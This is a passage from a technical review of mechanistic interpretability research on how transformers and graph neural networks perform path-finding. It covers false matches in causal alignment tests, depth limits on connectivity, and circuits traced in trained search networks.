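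The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, which may suggest that this map reflects what the model computes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally. They note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too. Other researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and a linear map may miss variables that a network stores in such shapes. The paper's title calls this a dilemma because allowing more flexible maps, which could capture these variables, also makes it possible to find structure that isn't there.

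A better safeguard may be to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences shared no names with the sentences used to learn the map. The map had apparently encoded facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the variable.

### Many perfect matches in tiny networks

False matches can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

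They searched in two ways. First, they removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the subnetworks, or circuits, that still computed XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logic gates. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed the interchange test for them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

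As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

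Many of these matches place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. This ambiguity is tolerable if the goal is to learn which search algorithm a network runs. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms fit equally well. XOR may be an unusually bad case, because its four distinct inputs before noise offer few ways to tell algorithms apart, whereas a path-finder can be tested on millions of graphs. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show that it does. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

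An explanation of a network may not have to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two algorithms predicted the same moves from a network on every graph and after every intervention, there might be little reason to argue about which one it runs. Researchers can distinguish breadth-first search from backward chaining, however, because the two predict different effects when the goal is changed halfway through.

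### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting maps to rotations or other linear functions blocks the construction in the theorem, but a linear map can still produce a false match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described one way this happens. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, u and v. The first, u, is −1 on the base input and +1 on the source input, but later layers don't use it. The second, v, is 0 on both inputs, but raising it would change the answer. Swapping u alone or v alone has no effect. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves the base from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so v rises to 1 and the answer changes.

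The patch activates a normally dormant pathway by using a difference between the two inputs that the network ignores. This makes it look as if the patch has located a variable that distinguishes the inputs and controls the answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It can also occur in practice. In a language model processing sentences about giving, patching a single direction in one layer changed the answer substantially, while patching the entire layer did not. Likewise, a full swap in the toy example gives (1, 0) and leaves v at 0.

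Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition also counts good explanations as illusions. A network may store a real variable along a direction that later layers read only in part. That direction also splits into a component that affects the output and one that doesn't, even though the explanation is sound. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The reply seems right about the definition, since a direction can be a good explanation even if later layers ignore one of its components. But this doesn't make the diagonal patch in the toy example any more faithful to the network. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching directions, and they look for the extra evidence it needs.

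In their 2026 paper, Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader class of false matches, which they call parasite features. In their example, an English language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. But a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

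The first coordinate is the new neuron, and the second is the direction that controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". A sentence about a man might have activations (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman (+1, −0.5). Both sentences continue with "is" because their subjects are singular. Swapping the diagonal component from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to each coordinate and gives (0, 0.5), so the model now writes "are". Unlike in the illusion of Makelov and colleagues, the model does use the direction that controls the verb, but that direction is unrelated to gender.

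Real models do not need an artificial neuron for this. A parasite feature requires a direction that separates the inputs into two classes and another that steers the output, and the two must not be parallel. The map then has to amplify the difference between the classes by some factor k. A swap between classes must carry the activations past the steering threshold, but a swap within a class must not change the answer:

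k × 2δ_disc > ε_max + δ_steer and k × ε_spread < ε_gap

Here δ_disc is the minimum distance of each class from the midpoint between them, and ε_spread is the largest difference within a class. Along the steering direction, δ_steer is the threshold beyond which the answer is settled, ε_max is the largest activation, and ε_gap is the smallest distance between any activation and the threshold. A suitable k exists if

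ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / 2δ_disc

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can join the two directions when the classes are compact and far apart. It gives a similar theorem for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in two real models with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The maps rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The unpatched model plainly doesn't follow this rule, so the result wouldn't mislead anyone. The second, more realistic task was two-digit addition, which Llama 3.1 8B does with over 99% accuracy. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, patching "no carry" from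 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map produced the predicted changes.

To check whether the variable was real, the researchers moved prompts to different points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. The inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the perpendicular one. In the same test on subject-verb agreement, the two directions were not perpendicular, and the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Removing the two coordinates from Llama lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing random coordinates. Other components may have compensated for the loss, but the same carry information could also change the answer by amounts other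 than ten, which a real carry would not do. The model may still represent the carry non-linearly.

### Implementation and explanation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem about physical systems. If a system implements a computation whenever some mapping links its states to the computation's states, then almost any object implements almost any computation. A common reply was that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem about unrestricted maps as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it still applies when the causal relations have to match.

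They still accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation of its activations makes the two match. Such a translation offers a way to control the network, at least in principle, and lets the researcher predict what each intervention will do. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is explanatory.

They illustrate the difference with two circuits for hierarchical equality. The usual one computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The other computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but a translation can recover this from the two values it does store, so by their definition it implements the usual circuit. But the interventions are awkward, because changing the first pair's variable in the translation requires replacing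 the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, not just a stored value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard see no reason to require more than a causal match if the only aim is to explain one fixed set of responses by one system. But researchers usually want to know what the system will do on new inputs or after further training. For that, the algorithm has to be encoded in "vehicles native to how the system works", so that a new input leads the system to set the right variable to the right value. Linear maps are a reasonable first choice because later layers can easily read information in that form, but the right restriction on the maps may differ between brains and networks, and from task to task.

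By this standard, the map that failed on new names explains little, even though it was perfectly accurate on familiar names. The standard is harder to apply before a map has been tested on new inputs. "Native" has no formal definition here, so in practice researchers have to judge an alignment map by how well it predicts.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

An alternative is to test whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their procedure alters parts of network 1 that play no role in the task, to make a variant that should still use the same algorithm. It then measures whether the variant's activations are closer to those of network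 1 or network 2, allowing for linear transformations. It does the same with the networks swapped, and repeats both comparisons many times. The score is 0 if each variant is always closer to its own original, and 1 if the comparisons go either way equally often.

They calibrated the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected partial similarity. On the sentences about giving, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different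 circuits in the two families, although two of the mixed pairs scored unexpectedly high.

For path-finding, a researcher could compare a trained network with networks built by hand to run breadth-first search or backward chaining, without needing an alignment map for N2 or V2. But the researcher would have to know which parts of each network are irrelevant to the task, because a mistake about this would produce variants that no longer share the original's algorithm.

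### Separating backward chaining from value iteration

The unrestricted map could fit both algorithms to one path-finder because it chose an answer for each mixture of base and source separately. A rotation can't do this, because it is the same for all graphs and the network's own layers have to turn the result of the swap into a move. If a learned rotation gives high accuracy for N2 on new pairs of graphs, and an equally thorough search finds no such rotation for V2, that would favour backward chaining, especially if the test includes many pairs like the one above, where the two algorithms answer D and A. Both searches should use the same type of map, and both should fail on an untrained network.

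A parasite feature could still pass the swap test. A network that uses some other method might have one direction that separates inputs where N2 is E from those where N2 is B, since the graph and the goal determine N2, and another direction that pushes the answer towards D. A linear map that combined the two directions would pass these swaps on the original base graph, where the answer should be D if N2 is E and A if N2 is B. The researcher can guard against this by varying the base as well as the source.

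```
Crossed base, goal G
S → A → E → F → G
S → D → B → C
```

On this graph, backward chaining goes to A if N2 is E and to D if N2 is B, so a direction that always pushes towards D now gives the wrong answer when N2 is E. To pass on both graphs, the network would need a direction that steers towards whichever branch contains E, and that direction would already implement much of backward chaining.

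Ablation provides another check. If the network uses N2, removing the coordinates that represent it should damage path-finding much more than removing random coordinates, unless other components compensate.

The earlier graph with two rewards separates the algorithms without any map, but a network trained only on graphs with one goal may do something unrelated to either algorithm when a graph has two. Graphs with one goal and unfamiliar node names are a fairer test. A rotation learned on one set of names should still work when the researcher swaps N2 between graphs with other names.

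## What theory says transformers and graph networks can compute

Comparing a network's depth with the longest paths it solves rules out some reference algorithms before anyone looks at its activations. Breadth-first search, backward chaining and value iteration take about one round per step of the path, and reachability doubling takes far fewer, but a network has only a fixed number of layers in which to run these rounds.

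### The argument from depth

Suppose a transformer answers in one pass, without writing intermediate steps, and each layer advances a search frontier by one step. Then L layers cover L steps. The example graph (S → A → B → C → G, with the dead end S → D → E → F) has a lookahead of 3, so a network that searches this way from one end needs at least three layers to choose between A and D. A two-layer network that reliably chooses correctly on such graphs must be using another method. It could be searching from both ends, since the two frontiers meet at B after two rounds, or joining sets of reachable nodes. It could also be using a shortcut that works on the test graphs, such as moving to the neighbour with more edges. The network's depth alone doesn't show which of these methods it uses.

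This result applies only to a single pass. A language model that writes out its steps runs all its layers again for each new piece of text, and a recurrent network gets more rounds by repeating its layers. In a convolutional network with three-by-three patches, information can travel at most one square per layer, so the network can't double its reach in every layer.

In a transformer, information can travel much further than one step per layer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, calculated exactly how far for a simplified transformer that decides which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. Each node starts with a list of itself and its neighbours. In each layer, it attends to every node whose list overlaps with its own and adds that node's list to its own. If each list covers nodes up to r steps away, the lists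 of two nodes can overlap when the nodes are up to 2r steps apart. Adding the other node's list extends the reach by another r steps, so each layer triples it from r to 3r.

On the example graph with two-way edges, S's list starts as {S, A, D}, which overlaps with the lists of A, B, D and E. B's list contains C and E's contains F, so after one layer S's list contains every node except G. The second layer adds G.

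A network of this kind with L layers can handle any graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. Ye and colleagues also proved that networks with non-negative weights can't do better, because there is always a graph of diameter 3^L + 1 on which the network fails. The two-layer networks they trained were reliable only for nodes up to 9 steps apart, and the three-layer networks only for nodes up to 27 steps apart. Solving nine-step paths in two layers rules out bidirectional search and doubling as well as the one-step algorithms, because even those two methods cover only four steps in two rounds.

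### Logarithmic depth

If each layer multiplies the distance information can travel, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved such a result in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* by comparing transformers with computers that exchange messages in rounds, none with enough memory for the whole problem. One attention layer can carry out one round of messages, and a constant number of rounds can reproduce one layer. Such computers can find the connected parts of a graph in about log D rounds, where D is the largest diameter of any part, so a transformer needs only log D layers, up to a constant factor.

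If a network with depth well below log N could solve connectivity, it would contradict a common conjecture that massively parallel computers need about log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles half that size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results, that logarithmic depth is sufficient and that it is necessary if the conjecture holds, to a family of problems equivalent to connectivity. The lower bound does not cover networks whose hidden states are about as wide as the input is long, or networks with an enormous number of blank extra positions to compute in.

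The general lower bound exempts wide networks. Sanford and colleagues point out that a hidden state as wide as the input is long can hold the whole input, which the network could then process at a single position. Many experiments use graphs of a few dozen nodes and hidden states of several hundred numbers, so the bound may not constrain them.

Proofs of this kind also involve large constants. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that d layers are enough to decide connectivity on any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. This covers graphs of up to 1,024 nodes with 40 layers, but gives no useful guarantee with six. The paper also notes that, under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size.

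Sanford and colleagues found a closer match between theory and training on a simpler task. Each letter in a string points to the letter that came right after its previous occurrence, and the network must follow k of these pointers. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" points to the "b" that came after the previous "a", and that "b" points to the "c" that came after the previous "b", so the answer for k = 2 is "c". They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough. Trained networks with four, five and six layers did well up to k = 4, 8 and 16, as this formula predicts, and their attention patterns closely resembled the intermediate results of the hand-built solution. This is good evidence that training can find doubling, but the pointers form a single chain, so the network never has to choose between branches.

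### Depth-first search with one, two and more layers

Ma and Sojoudi study a transformer that performs depth-first search in its output. It reads a list of edges, a goal and a start node, then writes the nodes in the order the search visits them, including the steps back out of dead ends.

A single layer can do this only if it is very wide. To find a child of node q, the network has to find an edge that starts at q and read where it ends. But the two ends of an edge are separate items in the list, and in the first layer the attention paid to the end of an edge cannot depend on the start beside it. The layer must therefore pass on information about all the edges at once. Ma and Sojoudi measure its capacity as the number of attention heads times the width of the hidden state times the bits per number, and call this the representation size. They prove that on dense graphs with N nodes it must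 grow in proportion to N². (An attention head is one of several lookups that a layer makes in parallel.)

With two layers, a size of about N log N is enough. For a thousand nodes, this is roughly ten thousand instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The first layer copies each item's predecessor into it, so the end of every edge now carries its start as well. The second has two heads:

- The forward head gives a high score to every child of the current node, and cancels it for nodes already in the written trace.
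- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the parent. It adds every node from which the search arrived at the current node and subtracts every node to which it went on, so finished excursions cancel out.

Suppose the trace on the example graph is S, D, E, F, E. The forward head finds E's child F but cancels it, because F is already in the trace. The search has entered E from D and from F, and has exited E to F, so only D remains for the backtracking head, and the network writes D. The parent is always a candidate, but the network chooses an unvisited child whenever there is one. The saving is in width, and Ma and Sojoudi do not claim a saving in parameters or running time.

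Further layers let the network look ahead before each move. For k layers, where k is at least 3, the horizon is

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, or 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps for three, four, five and six layers. One layer collects each node's direct successors, each layer after the third doubles the added reach, and the last layer makes the choice. If an unvisited child leads to the goal within the horizon, the network moves there. Otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. On the example graph the goal is four steps from S, so five layers are enough to choose A at once. With four layers, the network enters the dead end if its fixed order puts D first. The deeper construction needs attention in both directions, whereas language models usually let each position see only earlier ones.

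This network runs depth-first search from one written step to the next and reachability doubling within each step. A test on the written trace and a test on the activations would find different algorithms, and both would be correct. (Saparov and colleagues traced a similar growth of reachable sets in trained transformers, a process known as path merging.)

The table shows how many steps each method covers in one pass.

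| Method | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer from one end | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One step per layer from both ends | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Lookahead in Ma and Sojoudi's construction | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Following pointers, by Sanford and colleagues' theorem | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Doubling in every layer | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Tripling in every layer, as in Ye and colleagues | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |

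With up to five layers, Ma and Sojoudi's network searches no further than a network that advances one step per layer, because it uses some layers for preparation and for the final choice. A shallow network can therefore use doubling without finding longer paths than the one-step network.

### A whole frontier in one vector

A model that writes out its search in intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, must commit to one node at a time. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its output vector back in as the next input without choosing a word. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) showed by construction that such a vector can hold many nodes at once.

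In their task, the model has to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a start node. Each node has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the thought vector is the sum of the vectors of all nodes within c steps of the start, scaled to length 1. For the example graph, the sequence begins

S, then (S + A + D)/√3, then (S + A + D + B + E)/√5

and G joins at the fourth step. The first of the two layers copies both ends of each edge into a marker that follows the edge. In the second, the thought vector attends to every edge that starts at one of its nodes and adds the node at the other end. A filter then removes noise and makes the weights equal again. This is breadth-first search with all branches expanded in parallel, except that the vector keeps every node reached and not only the frontier. The superposition doesn't compress anything, because the vector needs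 about as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of continuous steps need not exceed the graph's diameter. They compare this with the best earlier result for a fixed number of layers, which takes n² written steps on a graph of n nodes, and leave open whether written steps must be less efficient. The gap now looks smaller, because depth-first search crosses each edge of its search tree at most twice, so Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network needs fewer than 2n moves. Continuous steps still have a large advantage on graphs with many branches and a small diameter.

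They also trained a two-layer transformer on problems with solutions of three or four steps. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts, while the same network solved about 75% with written steps. A twelve-layer network with written steps solved 83%, and guessing gives 50%. The two-layer network's first layer copied the ends of the edges, as in the construction. The table gives the second layer's average attention to each kind of edge. The frontier edges are a subset of the reached edges, and the edges on the correct path are a subset of the frontier edges.

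| Where the edge starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The thought vectors were also most similar to nodes on the correct path, then to other frontier nodes. So the trained network searches branches in parallel but doesn't weight them equally, and by the fourth step it strongly favours the right one. This unequal weighting resembles a search guided by a heuristic more than the breadth-first search of the construction.

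Training may explain part of the match. In stage i of training, the network had to output the i-th node of the correct path after i thoughts, which encourages the i-th thought to represent nodes i steps away. When Zhu and colleagues used a random frontier node as the target instead, the network still came to favour the correct path. Attention scores and similarities show what the vectors contain, but not how removing a node from them would change the answer.

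*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) suggests why training leads a model to track several branches at once. In a simplified two-layer model, the score that links a thought to the edges leaving its nodes stays bounded during training. The model can therefore follow local edges without putting all its weight on a single one.

### Message passing and Bellman-Ford

Graph neural networks have the graph built into their structure. Each node has its own hidden state, and in each layer it updates this state from those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node when edges have different lengths, has the same form:

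Bellman-Ford: d_new(v) = min over neighbours u of [d_old(u) + length(u, v)]

Message passing: h_new(v) = update(h_old(v), combination over neighbours u of message(h_old(u), length(u, v)))

A graph network can reproduce the Bellman-Ford update if each message is the sum of a neighbour's distance and the edge length, and the node takes the minimum of these sums. Bellman-Ford is also closely related to value iteration, but it minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. When all edges have length 1, the nodes that receive their first finite distance in round k are the breadth-first frontier of that round, so only graphs with unequal edge lengths can distinguish Bellman-Ford from breadth-first search.

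Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, predicted that a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm when its structure aligns with the algorithm's. A network aligns well if its modules can each perform one step of the algorithm and each step is easy to learn from examples. They measure alignment by multiplying the number of modules by the number of examples needed for the hardest step, so a smaller product means better alignment. A graph network only has to learn the Bellman-Ford update because its architecture supplies the loop, while an ordinary network has to learn the entire loop and should need many more examples. Their proof that better alignment reduces the number of examples needed assumes that the modules are trained one at a time, with the correct intermediate results as labels.

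Xu and colleagues trained whole networks without such labels, and the results matched the prediction. On a shortest-path game that took Bellman-Ford seven rounds, only graph networks with at least four rounds did well on new examples, with 94% accuracy at four rounds and 95% at seven. The four-round network had too few rounds to run the textbook algorithm, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it ran an optimised version. Four rounds could be enough because every node in their networks could read every other node. When messages travel only along the edges of the graph, they move at most one edge per layer, and Sanford and colleagues show that such networks need far more layers than transformers to decide connectivity.

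Alignment predicts how easily a network will learn a task, but the four-round result shows that it doesn't determine which algorithm the network learns. The original evidence was also narrow. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) points out that Xu and colleagues relied on the single example of Bellman-Ford when they extended their claim to dynamic programming, the much larger class of methods that solve a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones.

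Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied a graph network that combines messages by taking the minimum. It is trained on a few small graphs with a penalty for every non-zero weight. They proved that if the loss comes close enough to the lowest possible, the network must implement the Bellman-Ford algorithm, up to a small error, on graphs of any size. This follows because no accurate solution uses fewer non-zero weights than Bellman-Ford. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training gets that close, but it did in experiments with a similar penalty, and the learned weights approximated the Bellman-Ford update. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes, running a two-step network three times in a row gave a test error of 0.004, compared with 0.095 for a network trained without the penalty.

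*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to other problems, including minimum spanning trees, and proves that standard message-passing networks cannot learn some tasks. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) train small networks on the instructions a single node follows, then place them at every node. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting network can run breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford without error if nodes have a limited number of neighbours. Here the researchers choose the algorithm, and the network only has to learn its local steps.

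### What training finds

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Training may arrive at different ones, as Ye and colleagues found with ordinary two-layer transformers. The trained models were almost perfect on random 20-node graphs like those used in training, but failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in each chain is nine steps, exactly the distance two layers can cover in the simplified model.

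Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. In their simplified transformer, the weights divide into a part that extends paths through the graph and a part that counts edges and predicts that two nodes with many edges are connected. Graphs whose paths are short enough for the network to follow strengthen the first part during training. If too many graphs have longer paths, training strengthens the second part instead, because counting edges gives the right answer for many pairs of nodes that are too far apart for the algorithm. When they removed the graphs with longer paths from the training data, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the algorithm.

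Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find their two-layer depth-first search, under much more restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer and train only the part of the second that determines where its heads attend. The training graphs are all the same graph with the node names shuffled. In this graph, a short chain leads to a hub with several dead ends, and the trace visits each dead end and returns. The starting weights also follow a special pattern. If they all start equal instead, the backtracking head can stay inactive forever.

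Under these conditions, the error falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs very unlike the training graph. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs. Ma and Sojoudi prove all their theoretical results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. The theorem doesn't cover larger graphs, other training data or a first layer that has to be learned.

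Backward chaining is easier to learn in a tree, where every node except the root has one parent, so the path back from the goal never branches. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that a one-layer transformer learns to write the path from the goal to the root, including on trees it has not seen. With a second head, it also learns to write the path and then write it again in reverse. One head finds the next node while the other detects the root and switches direction. One layer is enough because the network writes down every step, so the theorem does not show that a deeper network would chain backward internally.

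*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the same group, removes the worked examples. The tree is hidden, and the network sees only its current node and its own history. It receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. After training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, it performs a randomised depth-first search that also succeeds on deeper trees. One head tracks the moves already tried at the current node, and the other detects dead ends and sends the search back up. Under the task's rules, repeating a move from the same node ends the episode, so the network can never return to a branch that it left before exploring all of it. This makes depth-first search the natural way to be sure of finding the goal.

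Both of these theorems, like Ma and Sojoudi's, concern networks that act or write one step at a time. Ye and colleagues analyse training for a network that answers in a single pass, but it identifies which nodes are connected rather than choosing a route. For an ordinary transformer that learns to pick the right first move in one pass, theory provides a list of candidate algorithms, and researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out which one training has produced.

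## Circuits traced in transformers trained on graph search

Two groups traced how small transformers find paths through graphs in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. One group found a network that chains backward from the goal and uses extra chains when the path is long. The other found networks that build up, for every node in the graph, a set of nodes connected to it, a method close to reachability doubling. The evidence is strongest for backward chaining on short paths.

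### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer on random binary trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal (a leaf) and the start (the root). The network must write the path from the root to the goal, so before each move it has to work out which child leads there. A tree has only one such path, so the training examples don't favour any particular search algorithm. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and no position can attend to later ones. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

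The example graph (S → A → B → C → G, with the dead end S → D → E → F) is a smaller tree of the same kind. According to the circuit that Brinkmann and colleagues traced, the network would choose its first move as follows:

1. Layer 1 copies the start of each edge into the position of its end, so the position of C in the edge B → C now holds both names. It also copies the goal's name, G, into the last position, where the network produces its answer.
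2. In layer 2, the last position looks for the edge that ends at G and copies the start of that edge, C.
3. Layers 3, 4 and 5 repeat this step and retrieve B, A and S.
4. The chain has reached the current node, S, so the network moves to the node just below it, A.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the attention heads that climb the tree. The first layer only prepares the edges, so six layers can climb five steps.

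Probes support the first step. After layer 1, a probe could recover the complete edge from the position of the edge's end node with an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) At the position of the start node the score was 0.19, because information about the end node, which comes later in the input, isn't available there.

The evidence for the climb comes from causal scrubbing. If the hypothesis is right, the head in layer 3 writes the node two steps above the goal. The researchers took two trees with the same node in that position and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. They did the same for the other layers. The network kept nearly 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. Two trees that share one node near the goal often require different moves, so a head that stored the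 chosen move would probably have failed this test. But causal scrubbing can't show whether putting E in place of B would send the network to D. That would take a full interchange test.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, so their analysis also covers only part of what the network learned. Their preliminary observations suggest that the network uses similar mechanisms, with some variations, for other edge orders.

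### Spare chains and a rule of thumb for longer paths

A 16-node tree can contain paths much longer than five steps. Suppose the upper branch of the example graph has three more nodes.

```
S → A → B → C → I → J → K → G
S → D → E → F
```

The chain from G retrieves K, J, I, C and B in layers 2 to 6, and runs out of layers before it reaches A. The network can compensate by running other chains at positions it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas, or starts of edges whose names layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the chain at one of them starts at I, it retrieves C, B and A by the end of layer 4. The last position has reached I by then, so it can copy the register's chain and get from I to A in one layer.

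The node where each register starts can't depend on the goal, because the goal comes later in the input. Each register tends to start at a node with a particular name. For example, position 36 usually starts at node 6, but starts at another node if node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Whether a useful chain is available therefore depends partly on luck.

A probe could read the expected chain from a register after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the network uses these chains, the researchers replaced the registers' activations with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones. The registers therefore matter for long paths, but the experiment measured only how much the answer changed, not whether a particular false chain leads to the wrong move that the hypothesis predicts.

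The network also uses a heuristic when the chains don't connect. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of the node it starts from and lowers the score of the node it ends at. The two effects roughly cancel out for most inner nodes, but a leaf's score is only lowered. The edge into a child of the current node is excluded, so the child's score isn't lowered, and it is raised if the child has children of its own. This favors children that aren't immediate dead ends. The heuristic doesn't help at S on the example graph, where both A and D have children. It helps more on the long paths in the training data, which have few side branches.

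On paths of more than five steps, the heads in the first four layers still passed causal scrubbing. Scrubbing the heads in the last two layers made the network confidently choose wrong moves, so these heads do more than climb the tree. When the researchers repeated the test but left intact what these heads read from the registers and the ends of edges, the network recovered most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This is weaker support than the result on short paths because the test replaced less.

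### Training on graphs that require search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* moves from trees to directed graphs without loops, in which a node can have several parents. The network reads a shuffled list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal. The main model has six layers with one attention head each and a hidden size of 16, and its positions can attend in both directions. Saparov and colleagues trained it on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes, generating new ones throughout training so that it could not memorise them. They compared three ways of generating graphs:

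- The naïve method arranges the nodes in a line, gives each node a few parents to its left, and picks the start and the goal at random. It very rarely produces graphs that need much search, and a lookahead above 6 is astronomically unlikely.
- The star method draws several chains of equal length from the start and puts the goal at the end of one of them.
- The balanced method first chooses the lookahead, with all values equally likely. It draws a chain of that length from the start to the goal and adds other branches that are at least as long. It then adds a chain leading into the start and more nodes with random connections, so that the network can't rely on clues such as the start being the only node without a parent.

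The network trained on naïve graphs had 99% accuracy on new naïve graphs but only 26% on balanced graphs with a lookahead of 5. The one trained on star graphs had at least 92% accuracy on balanced graphs at every lookahead but reached only 65% on naïve graphs. The one trained on balanced graphs had at least 96% accuracy on all three kinds, up to the maximum lookahead of 20.

### Reconstructing the computation

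Brinkmann and colleagues formed a hypothesis about each part of their network and tested it. Saparov and colleagues instead reconstructed the network's computation separately for each input, in five steps:

1. Run the network and record its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight at the last position, once to zero and once to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than a set threshold, mark that attention operation as important. (The large value matters because some positions attended to everything except one other position, and the small weight carried the information.)
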